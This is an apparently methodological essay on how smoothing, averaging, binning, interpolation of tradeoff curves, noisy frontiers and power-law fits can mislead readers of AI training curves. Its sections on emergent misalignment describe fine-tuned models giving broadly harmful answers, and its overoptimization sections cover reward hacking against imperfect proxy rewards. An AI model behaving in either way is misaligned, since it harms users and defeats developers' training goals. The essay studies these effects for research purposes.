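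The lag is 99 measurements, which may be many more than 99 training steps. If the team tests the model only every 25 steps, the lag is 2,475 steps. The Weights & Biases dashboard's default smoothing now accounts for how densely the points are spaced, but it was previously a plain exponential average, to match TensorBoard, another dashboard. The same α can therefore produce different curves in different versions of the Weights & Biases dashboard.

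The dashboard also offers averages that use points on both sides of each step. These remove the lag but start to rise too soon. For example, a centred average of 201 points begins to climb 100 steps before a jump. The raw data stay visible as a faint line by default, but if users switch that line off, the figure no longer shows how much the smoothing changed the curve.

Error bars computed after smoothing are too narrow. Suppose a model's true score is constant and each raw measurement has a standard deviation of 10 points. A team averages the last 200 smoothed values and estimates the standard error with the usual formula, dividing their standard deviation by √200, which gives about 0.03 points. The real standard error is about 0.5 points, 16 times as large, because neighbouring smoothed values share nearly all their data and so are not independent.

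Smoothing each seed's curve and then computing the spread across seeds is more defensible. The resulting spread suits a claim about the average over a stretch of training, but it understates how much a single checkpoint, such as the one a company releases, could differ from that average.

### Waves from pure noise

In 1927 Slutsky took a moving average of numbers drawn in a public lottery and got a series that resembled a business cycle, as Pollock recounts in *Spurious Cycles in Macroeconomic Data*. Yule published related work on random series the same year. Weisstein's *Slutzky-Yule Effect* defines the effect as an irregular oscillation that a moving average can produce even when the original data has none.

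The waves appear because neighbouring averages share most of their data. With α = 0.99, smoothed values 50 steps apart still have a correlation of about 0.6, so a line that is high tends to stay high for a while. Raw noise from a normal distribution crosses its mean about every 2 steps, and the smoothed version crosses about every 22. Over 1,000 steps, a model that never changed would seem to get better and worse several times.

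These waves are small. If a team scores 50 answers at each step and the true rate of bad answers is 10%, the standard deviation is 4.2 percentage points for the raw rate and 0.3 for the smoothed rate. But if someone hides the raw line and the vertical axis rescales to fit the smoothed one, the waves fill the plot.

Pollock denies that the filters economists commonly use today can create false cycles. Similarly, the exponential average removes the fast fluctuations in the noise and leaves the slow ones that were already there. It is a mistake to treat these slow fluctuations as events in training. A team can check for this mistake by generating noise with the same variance, smoothing it in the same way, and seeing whether the slow fluctuations are as large as those in its figure.

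### Averages that match no run

Averaging across runs can hide a jump even without smoothing. Suppose five runs jump from 0 to 1, with no scores in between, at steps 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000. If researchers test them every 200 steps, the average scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which lie on a straight line. Testing at every step would show a staircase, but applying an exponential average would turn it back into something close to a straight line.

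Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts Estes's 1956 warning that an average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. The article is about people and animals who discover a rule suddenly but at different times, so the group average mixes those who have the rule with those who don't. Its examples of the problem include work by one of its own authors.

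A textbook chapter, *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, simulates 100 learners. Each one stays at chance for a while and then improves in a nearly straight line. They start improving at very different times but at similar rates. The average curve rises smoothly from the first trial, although no individual learner's curve does. The simulation imitates the results of a 1953 experiment with rats.

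The chapter also gives Estes's rule that a curve keeps its shape under averaging if each of its constants either stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on x. For example, averaging several curves of the form y = a·log x gives a curve of the same form, whose constant is the average of their a values. The exponential y = a + b·e^(−cx) breaks the rule because c is inside the exponent, and the power law y = a·x^b breaks it for the same reason. Averaging exponentials with different rates gives a curve that looks much like a power law. According to the chapter, psychologists long believed that practice improves skill by a power law partly because they had fitted averages. When Heathcote and colleagues fitted each individual's data in 2000, an exponential fit better.

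Averaging also changes steepness. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* warns against naive averaging with the example of five people who differ in ability but whose error rates rise equally fast with difficulty. If five S-curves σ(x − m) have midpoints m of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, their average is about 40% as steep at its centre as each curve is at its own midpoint.

Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004), in *The learning curve*, argued that the gradual curve in several standard animal experiments is an artefact of group averaging, and that most individuals improve abruptly. Harris followed their suggestion to fit each animal separately, but found that rats often began responding late and then increased their responding relatively gradually. A model in which an association grows steadily and produces responses once it passes a threshold fitted each rat's data equally well.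 So a smooth average doesn't establish whether individuals improve gradually or abruptly.

Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, recommend lining up the individual curves at the point where each reaches a set criterion, and then averaging them. In the five-run example, this recovers the jump exactly. But with noisy data, it can create a jump where there is none. For example, if runs fluctuate around 50 with no trend and researchers line them up where each first exceeds 70, every run will be at or below 70 just before that point and above 70 at it, so the average will jump there. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the test answers to find the crossing point and plotting the other half.

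### Bins, spans and polynomials

Binning replaces all the measurements in an interval with their average. Suppose 12 successive checkpoints of a model give these percentages of harmful answers:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 12, 12, 12, 6, 6, 6, 6

Averaging in bins of two gives 0, 0, 6, 12, 6 and 6, so harm rises to a peak and then halves. Bins of six give 2 and 8, which show only a rise. The first 6 in the narrow bins appears because the jump in harm falls in the middle of a bin, and no checkpoint before the peak scored 6.

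Moore and Kuchibhotla attribute the belief that animals learn slowly partly to binning, because averaging each day's session hides rapid improvement within it. A moving window can also hide rapid changes if it runs across a real break. In *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, a window that crossed the borders between sessions produced a smooth S-curve for 20 subjects and hid the effects of the breaks. A change of data partway through AI training is a similar break, so a team should restart the smoothing there.

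Local regression, often called LOESS, is a more flexible alternative. To find the smoothed value at x₀, the software takes the nearest share of the points, called the span, and fits a line by minimising

Σ wᵢ·(yᵢ − a − b·(xᵢ − x₀))²

The weights wᵢ fall to zero at the edge of the window. The fitted value at x₀ becomes one point on the curve, and the software repeats the fit at the next x₀. Suppose a score jumps at step 500 of a 1,000-step run with evenly spaced measurements. A span of 10% spreads the rise over steps 450 to 550, while a span of 50% spreads it over steps 250 to 750, which makes the jump look like steady growth over half of training. A narrow span keeps more of the noise, so neither setting is right in general, and a claim about the speed of a change should hold at several spans.

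Fitting one polynomial to the whole curve avoids choosing a span but creates other problems, which Gelman and Imbens (2019) discuss in *Why High-Order Polynomials Should Not Be Used in Regression Discontinuity Designs*. These designs estimate the effect of a rule, such as a scholarship cutoff, from the gap in outcomes between people just above and just below the cutoff. With polynomials of the third degree or higher, points far from the cutoff can strongly influence the estimated gap, which also changes with the degree chosen. Gelman and Imbens recommend local linear or quadratic fits instead. The same advice applies to fitting separate curves before and after a suspected jump in training.

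### How abruptly emergent misalignment appears

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. If the misalignment appears abruptly, developers might catch it by watching for a sudden signal inside the model, but if it develops gradually, they would need to set a limit on how much is acceptable.

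In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained a very small adapter, an add-on whose weights change while the rest of the model stays fixed. They tracked the direction in which its weights moved and reported a sharp transition. Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in Emergent Misalignment*, examined changes in the model's outputs. According to the summary in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), they found that alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour and worsened last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A sudden change in a model's outputs is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in its alignment.

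Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated Turner's set-up with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and risky financial advice. They saved the adapter every five steps and computed the cosine of the angle between v_{t−5} − v_t and v_{t+5} − v_t, where v_t is the adapter's position at step t. The cosine is −1 if the adapter moves in a straight line and +1 if it doubles back. When the adapter hardly moves, random jitter alone can push the cosine well above −1, so they left out steps with movement below a cutoff. A different cutoff could add or remove a spike.

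One paper found a spike near step 200 when the model was first trained on bad advice, but no such spike when training switched to good advice or back to bad. The paper concluded that the spike did not track misalignment, but its data can't rule out a link. It scored behaviour at every 25th checkpoint, which would be every 125 steps, too far apart to show whether behaviour changed at step 200 or 50 steps later. The spike also came from a run with a small adapter, while the misalignment scores used for comparison came from a run with a larger one.

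In their stronger result, just 40 examples of good advice at first seemed to realign the model, and training it on bad advice again no longer had much effect. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Each model completed 240 prompts three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. In one DeepSeek run, the gap between the two copies stayed near zero until step 8 of about 40, then widened sharply. The onset also varied with the seed. In two runs of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 in one and step 12 in the other, so averaging them would have blurred the onset.

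They dated the onset of misalignment with a significance test, so the date depends on how many answers they scored. Suppose the gap grows steadily from 0 to 1.2 points over 40 steps, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2.5. The gap becomes significant at about step 9 with 720 answers from each copy, and at about step 17 with 180. In both cases misalignment would seem to emerge late, although it had been growing since the first step. This weakens the general claim that misalignment comes after the model has learned the task, though it doesn't explain the DeepSeek run, where the plotted gap itself bends. The claim also failed for training on reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared early.

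In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) plotted harmlessness scores against the loss on the fine-tuning data rather than against training steps. In most cases, misalignment rose gradually as the logarithm of the loss fell, which is compatible with a sudden change over time. If misalignment rises by 5 points each time the loss halves, and the loss halves three times in the first 30 steps and once in the next 300, a plot against steps will show a jump of 15 points followed by a near-plateau.

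| Study | Quantity plotted | Spacing | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Share of 400 answers judged misaligned but coherent | About 125 steps, or 1,000 training examples | Early rise on bad advice |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Gap in average score between two copies | 4 or 5 steps, or 512 to 640 training examples | Flat, then steep in one DeepSeek run |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average harmlessness score | By training loss, not steps | Gradual in most cases |

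The amount of training in a "step" varies between studies. Five steps covered 40 examples in Rao's study and 640 in Schreiber and Goldstein's. Misalignment also appears in far fewer steps with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

No documented reanalysis of an alignment result appears to depend on smoothing alone. Rao and colleagues base their challenge on answer length and on a signal that did not recur, and the other disagreements come from different data, horizontal axes and checkpoint spacing. The artefacts described above are therefore a reason to read these curves cautiously, but they have not been shown to explain them. The evidence supports an abrupt change in some runs but does not show that emergent misalignment generally develops abruptly. When a run is scored every 125 steps, a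 change that takes 5 steps can look the same as one that takes 100, so a better test would score several runs at every step around the suspected change and report how many steps the rate in each run took to go from 10% to 90% of its final value.

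## Joining the points of a tradeoff curve

Many tradeoff curves have so few points that researchers join them with straight lines instead of smoothing them. Each line covers settings that nobody tested. In the invented chatbot example, one such line passed through 60 for helpfulness and 84 for harmlessness, just above the rival chatbot, which scored 60 and 82. A developer could get the scores on the line without training anything new, by tossing a coin to decide which of the two chatbots at the line's ends handles each conversation. The coin toss matches the rival on helpfulness and beats it on harmlessness, even though the rival is on the frontier of single chatbots.

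### Tossing a coin between two systems

The same trick works for any two systems if both axes show averages or rates. Scott, Niranjan and Prager, in *Realisable Classifiers* (1998), proved it for ROC curves, which plot the share of real cases that a detector catches against the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. To get a false-alarm rate f between the rates fₐ and f_b of two detectors, a user picks detector b with probability

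(f − fₐ)/(f_b − fₐ)

and detector a otherwise. With false-alarm rates of 0.3 and 0.5, a fair coin gives 0.4, and the catch rate also lands halfway between the two detectors' rates. The outermost set of such lines is the convex hull, and any detector below it is worse than some mixture of others. Scott and colleagues drew the hull for artificial data, thyroid diagnoses and satellite images, then tested the mixtures on cases they had not used. The results matched the predicted hull.

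Tossing a coin to choose between two models gives a score on the line joining them only if the coin is tossed once for each unit that the score averages over. Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of attempts against one model and 40% against the other. Tossing a fair coin for each request gives a success rate of 21%, which is on the line. If the axis instead shows the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, the two models score 18% and 99%, and the midpoint of the line is 59%. Tossing a coin for each request then gives 91%. Tossing once per user and keeping the result for all ten attempts gives an average of 59%.

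### When one axis is a ratio

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, does not mix this way. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, give an example with 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones. These could be an AI agent's transcripts with and without sabotage. At a strict setting, a detector finds 5 true positives and raises 5 false alarms, so its precision is 0.50. At a looser setting, it finds 10 true positives and raises 30 false alarms, so its precision falls to 0.25.

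To find 6 true positives on average, a user picks the looser setting one time in five. False alarms then average 5 + (30 − 5)/5 = 10, so precision is 6/16 = 0.375, whereas the straight line between the two points gives 0.45.

| True positives | False positives | Precision from mixing | Precision on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.318 | 0.40 |
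| 8 | 20 | 0.286 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.265 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

The looser setting flags 40 cases and the strict one flags 10. The user picks the looser setting a fifth of the time, but it produces half of the flags, so the mixture's precision is 0.375, halfway between 0.50 and 0.25.

The error can be large when positives are rare and the points are far apart. In another of Davis and Goadrich's examples, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, a detector finds 2% of the positives with perfect precision at one setting and flags everything at the next measured setting. Joining these two points with a straight line gives an area under the curve of 0.50, while correct interpolation gives 0.031.

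Recall, the share of real cases found, is also a fraction, but its denominator is 20 at every setting, so it can be interpolated linearly. Linear interpolation gives wrong values when the denominator changes with the system, as it does for the share of harmful replies that are deceptive, the cost per solved task, and the incoherence measure of Hägele and colleagues. The remedy is to interpolate the numerator and denominator separately, then divide.

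### Mixing policies on a KL axis

Researchers who train models against a reward often plot the reward against KL divergence. For a policy π, meaning a rule for producing answers, and a starting policy π₀, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

summed over all possible answers y, with natural logarithms. A coin toss between two policies has at most the average of their KL divergences. To see why, imagine that someone writes down each toss beside the answer it led to, and compares this record with answers from the starting policy, each beside the result of an irrelevant toss. The KL divergence between the two records is exactly the average for the two policies. Erasing the tosses removes information that helped to tell the records apart, so it cannot increase the divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use this step in a proof.

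Mixing can even remove the divergence altogether. If the starting policy gives two answers with equal probability, a policy that always gives the same one of them has a KL of log 2, about 0.69. An equal mixture of the policy that always gives the first answer and the policy that always gives the second is identical to the starting policy, so its KL is 0. On a plot of average reward against KL, a mixture of two policies is on the straight line between them or to the left of it, so the line is a cautious estimate.

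If the axis shows the square root of KL, as some well-known plots do, choosing between two models by coin toss may not achieve the tradeoffs on the straight line joining them. For example, suppose a starting model has a reward of 0, and a trained one has a reward of 1 and a KL of 4. Using each model half the time gives a reward of 0.5 and a KL between 1.3 and 2, because the two models' KLs average 2 and hiding which model was used lowers that by at most 0.69. On the square-root axis, the trained model is at 2, so the line reaches a reward of 0.5 at 1, which is a KL of 1. The coin toss can't achieve that, though another training method might.

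Some methods mix settings on purpose. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing n at random from a Poisson distribution and adding one, so that there is always an answer. Adjusting a single constant then gives every tradeoff between the whole-number settings. In the paper's idealised model, the KL of this mixture is at most 0.007 above the lowest possible for the same reward-model score.

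### Frontiers drawn through lucky points

When scores are noisy, the frontier tends to favor points whose scores were raised by chance. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a chatbot that all have true scores of 70 for helpfulness and 70 for harmlessness, and measures each score with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the frontier will contain 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, versions. A frontier always slopes downwards, since otherwise one version would beat another on both scores, so the figure will usually show a tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness where there is none. The version that seems most helpful will score 74.6 on average, because it is the one with the highest of ten random errors.

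Engineers who optimize for several goals at once have often met this problem. In *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-objective Optimisation* (2021), a search on a standard test problem returned a frontier well beyond the best possible one. The true averages of the chosen solutions were worse than that frontier showed, and some solutions were clearly worse than others on both goals. *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) reports a similar result in simulated experiments. Lucky outliers made up the apparent frontier, and measuring the same solutions again did not reproduce it.

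Luck can account for much of a gain, as in this AI example with a single score. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an automatic search produced seven candidate prompts for a research agent. On the 24 tasks used for the search, the reward rose from 0.672 with the original prompt to 0.874 with the best one. The gain persisted on 500 new tasks but was only about 40% as large, with the reward rising from 0.702 to 0.781. The researchers attribute the difference to choosing the best prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge, and they doubt that the prompt had memorised what the judge rewarded.

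The usual way to correct for picking the best settings is to choose them on one set of prompts, measure them again on another, and plot only the second measurements. Davis and Goadrich give this advice for the convex hull, because building a hull means picking the best points. If the claim is about a training method, the second measurement also needs newly trained models, since the first models may have done well because of their random seeds.

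Some of the chosen points may no longer be on the frontier after the second measurement, but the figure should still include them. *Mind the Gap* (2022) shows that deleting them makes the frontier look better than it is, because the deletion is another round of selection, this time on the test data.

Remeasuring only the winners will miss a good setting that had bad luck the first time. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) lists both this error of exclusion and the more familiar error of inclusion. A team that can take more measurements should therefore also remeasure the points just behind the frontier. When remeasuring isn't practical, statistical formulas can shrink the winners' scores instead. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several of these formulas and finds that the right one depends on the size of the effects and on what the experimenter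 wants to know.

Noise also affects comparisons between two frontiers. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots reward against KL for a new training algorithm and an established one, with smoothed curves that separate in places. According to the caption, the differences mostly appear to be noise, but a reader who saw only the curves could easily conclude that one algorithm was better.

### The overoptimization curves

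Gao and colleagues plotted the best-known curves of reward against KL, studying what happens when a model is optimized for an imperfect reward past the point of real benefit. Their gold reward model, which stood in for human judgement, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90% of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The model that wrote the answers had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments.

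"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" defines the distance d as the square root of KL because KL behaves like a squared distance. Its equation for best-of-n is R = d(α − βd), where R is the gold score relative to the starting model. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, R peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which is about 148 answers per prompt by the paper's formula for KL. At d = 3, or about 22,000 answers, R has fallen to 0.75, although the proxy score is still rising.

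The best-of-n curve needs no lines drawn between its points, because the team could use one large pool of answers to a prompt to calculate the average result for every n smaller than the pool, as if they had drawn every possible subset. But neighbouring points then share most of their answers, so the smoothness of the curve is not independent evidence for the equation. The smoothness also comes from averaging over many prompts. On a single prompt in the paper, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer selected from 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The answer selected from 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, and the answer selected from 30,000 was a pothole and scored 0.55.

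Their equation for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so the team said it probably fails near the origin. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but it gave much worse predictions at larger distances. The team also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of d. This adds a constant to fit, and the best-fitting exponents were small, which makes the two equations nearly the same. The logarithm is therefore a convenient choice between two forms that fit the data about equally well.

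The best-of-n equation also passed a stronger test than the reinforcement learning equation. It correctly predicted data that the team had not yet collected. For reinforcement learning, the team fitted the constants to the early part of each curve and checked the equation against the later part, but they had already seen the later part when they chose the equation.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged other limits. Nearly all the results come from one set of prompts and one family of models, and their reinforcement learning mostly used default settings. The gold model may share errors with the proxies, and it can't show what happens when people's labels differ from what they want. The models were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so Gao and colleagues advised caution in extrapolating to models that could. α and β also varied less regularly with the amount of training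 data than with the proxy's size.

Others who cite the work tend to leave out these limits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between proxy and true reward grows in "predictable functional forms" and adds, "The result is clear." The result is clear for this set-up, but the original paper includes a request for others to confirm it in other set-ups.

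### The horizontal position of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues did not measure the KL of best-of-n sampling. Like many others, they calculated it as

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by proxy score and giving each a position u between 0 and 1. A random answer is equally likely to have any position, while the best of n random answers has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over these best-of-n answers. Since log u averages −1/n for them, the result is log n − (n − 1)/n.

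This formula treats the answers as a continuum, with no answer likely enough to turn up twice. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that for real models the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL. If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, choosing the best of 1,000 answers changes nothing, so the true KL is 0, but the formula gives 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9.

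| Possible answers, all equally likely | True KL at n = 1,000 | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

With 100 possible answers, the KL cannot exceed log 100, or 4.6, however many answers the model writes. Beirami and colleagues proved that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is therefore sure to be accurate when n²δ is far below 1, though the table's last row shows that it can be accurate outside that range too. It is usually accurate for long, varied replies but not for short factual ones. When they tested Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the question "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at about 20 answers.

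They also offer a better estimate that uses ε, the starting model's probability for the winning answer. When nε is large, so that the model would often write that answer anyway, the estimate is close to log(1/ε). When nε is small, it reduces to the old formula. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the estimate's average is never below the true KL. This held in tens of thousands of numerical trials.

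The correction moves best-of-n points to the left without changing their heights, so any fall in the gold score between 1,000 and 60,000 answers remains. Gao and colleagues' advance prediction is also unaffected, because their d depends only on n, and the equation can be read as a relation between n and the gold score. The correction does change the claim that the gold score peaks at a particular distance from the starting model. If the model always gave the same answer to half the prompts and had a vast number of rare answers to the other half, the average KL at n = 1,000 would be about 2.95, half the formula's value. The fitted α and β would change too, and perhaps the equation itself, because the error grows with n as the model runs out of new answers. Working out how far the published curves would move requires the probabilities of the winning answers.

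Moving only the best-of-n points to the left changes comparisons with other methods. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the same gain and to reach the later decline, and the shift widens both differences. Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published best-of-n tradeoffs conservative. That is right for a win rate judged by the reward model itself, which keeps rising with n. But once a gold score has passed its peak, moving the curve left lowers the score at a given KL.

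The plot against KL still doesn't establish that best-of-n is the better method. Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare methods, because a model's KL can grow a lot through changes unrelated to the reward. When they put the proxy score on the horizontal axis instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher gold score. Neither axis shows how much computation each method uses per answer. At n = 1,000, best-of-n generates a thousand answers for every one it delivers, while a model trained by reinforcement learning generates one.

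### Later tests of the rise and fall

An imperfect proxy does not have to produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that is wrong by the same amount on every answer. Such a proxy ranks answers exactly as the true reward does, so choosing by it never lowers the true reward.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out when the decline occurs. They write Q(u) for the average true quality of answers at position u in the proxy's ranking, so the expected quality of the best of N is

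V(N) = ∫ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du

As N grows, the weight moves towards the top of the ranking. For large N, about 63% is in the top 1/N and 95% in the top 3/N. V can fall only if Q turns down somewhere, meaning that higher proxy scores there go with worse answers. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward is bounded, the result depends on how often the noise is extreme. With normally distributed noise, more answers always help. Somewhat heavier tails (a Laplace distribution) lead to a plateau, and very heavy tails eventually bring quality back to that of a random answer. If bad answers have noisier scores than good ones, even normal noise can push quality below random. Gao and colleagues had made a similar point about normal noise, and concluded that something else must be causing the decline they saw.

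Gui and colleagues found that declines were rare in real data. Among 65 combinations of task and reward model in a public collection, declines occurred only in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, no reward model given both question and answer produced a clear decline. When one of these models was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower at 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8).

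They counted a decline only if the confidence interval for the drop from the peak to the last point excluded zero after accounting for how the peak was chosen. This is stricter than looking for a hump, because even without a real decline, the highest point of a noisy curve will be above its last point unless they are the same point. They also chose a limit on N using half the data and checked its benefit on the other half.

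These results do not contradict the 2022 curves. The public collection has only 32 answers per prompt and the mathematics test had 256, while Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 and included some very small proxies. Gui and colleagues stress that a curve still rising at the largest N may fall later. But the results are evidence against treating the rise and fall as a general law of imperfect rewards.

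Khalaf and colleagues had gone further towards such a law. They claim to prove that for any bounded true reward, the best-of-n curve can only rise steadily, fall steadily, or turn once, at a peak or a dip. A counterexample shows that this is too strong. Suppose that, in the proxy's ranking, the bottom 90% of answers are worth 0, those from there up to the top 0.1% are worth 1, those from there up to the top 0.001% are worth 0, and the rest are worth 1. Average quality is then 0.10 for one answer, 0.95 for the best of 50, 0.18 for the best of 20,000 and 1.00 for the best of a million. Gui and colleagues more safely claim only that the curve has no more turns than Q. A team that stops at the first peak is therefore assuming that Q turns once.

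Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts. They asked how the best achievable gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their theory predicts that the score grows in proportion to √(log M), and for the smallest proxy this explained 99.2% of the variance. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The two fits are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles over the range tested, from 6.4 to 12.6, and the square root function is nearly linear over a doubling. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(log M) fit significantly better.

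The paper still uses the old formula for KL, but this doesn't affect its main result, which concerns the height of the peak and not its horizontal position. Two other choices matter more. The paper picks the best n on the same prompts it uses to measure the peak, which biases every peak upwards, though probably only slightly. It also increases M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest data set covers 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The trend may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons.

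The KL at which overoptimization starts varies between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of the Pythia model without the usual penalty on drifting from the starting point. At similar KL values, the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimized, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models had not collapsed. A KL limit that is safe for one model may be wrong for a model of another size.

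Gao and colleagues also predicted, but did not test, what happens if developers retrain the reward model k times during training. Their equation for reinforcement learning gains a term β·d·log k, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran the experiment with a simulated gold model. Overoptimization shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. The derivation assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

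Other researchers have reused the reinforcement-learning equation for methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score and found that the equation had half the error of a quadratic in KL. The quadratic is a weak comparison because it has no square-root term and so can't rise steeply at first. The best-of-n equation, α√KL − β·KL, would have been a harder test with the same number of constants. *RePO* (2025) fitted the equation with a different quantity for d, the average margin by which the model prefers the better answer in each training pair. An equation with two free constants that has the right shape for both quantities conveniently summarizes a curve that rises and then falls, but a good fit is weak evidence that distance in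 KL causes that shape.

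## Fitting a power law

After choosing an equation, researchers must decide which runs to include, how to penalise errors, how to search for the best constants and how to check the result. The best-documented example of these choices is the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a power law that developers use to decide how large a language model to train. It describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Other researchers later reconstructed its data and corrected its constants, but its main recommendation still held.

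### From the equation to the residuals

The power law y = a·x^b has no floor, but many measured quantities do. Even a perfect model can't predict every next word, so researchers often write the pretraining loss as L = E + A/N^α, where N is the number of parameters and E is the loss that remains however large the model gets. On log-log axes, the slope of this curve is −α·(L − E)/L. If α is 0.35 and the floor makes up two thirds of the loss, the slope is only −0.12. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can easily make an exponent appear less than half its true size.

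A floor can matter for alignment measurements too. The judge in the invented deception study might wrongly flag one honest reply in a hundred. Subtracting that 1% before fitting would raise the exponent from 0.38 to 0.51 and the predicted rate for a model of 1,024 billion parameters from 32% to about 47%.

The choice of runs can matter as much, as leaving out the smallest model showed earlier.

The loss function determines how much each miss affects the fit. Least squares on logarithms penalises a gap between 1% and 2% as heavily as one between 10% and 20%, which gives small counts a lot of influence. One more deceptive reply from the smallest model would lower the exponent from 0.38 to 0.33, while one more from the largest would raise it by only 0.01. The Chinchilla paper used the Huber loss, which for a gap z between logarithms is z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise. With the paper's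 δ of 0.001, a 5% miss counts about 100 times as much as a 0.1% miss, compared with 2,500 times as much under squared error.

A formula gives the best constants for a plain power law when the fit minimizes squared errors on logarithms. No such formula exists once the equation has a floor, so an optimizer starts from a guess and adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the total loss, stopping when the improvement becomes negligible. It may stop at constants that are better than any nearby but not the best overall, so researchers run it from many guesses and keep the best result. The Chinchilla team used a grid of 4,500 starting guesses.

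Repeating this search on resampled data gives a bootstrap interval. The last step is to check the residuals, the differences between the points and the curve, which should scatter randomly around zero. If they are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, the curve has the wrong shape, even if the residuals are small.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

Many curves other than power laws look straight on log-log axes over a limited range. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight on these axes. They wrote that being straight is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for power-law behavior".

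They also showed that the usual way of measuring the slope, fitting a line to the logarithms of a histogram, can be very inaccurate. With 10,000 values from a power law whose exponent was 2.5, this method gave exponents between 1.2 and 1.5, while maximum likelihood gave 2.5. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, also found that line-fitting was biased and that maximum likelihood was far more robust.

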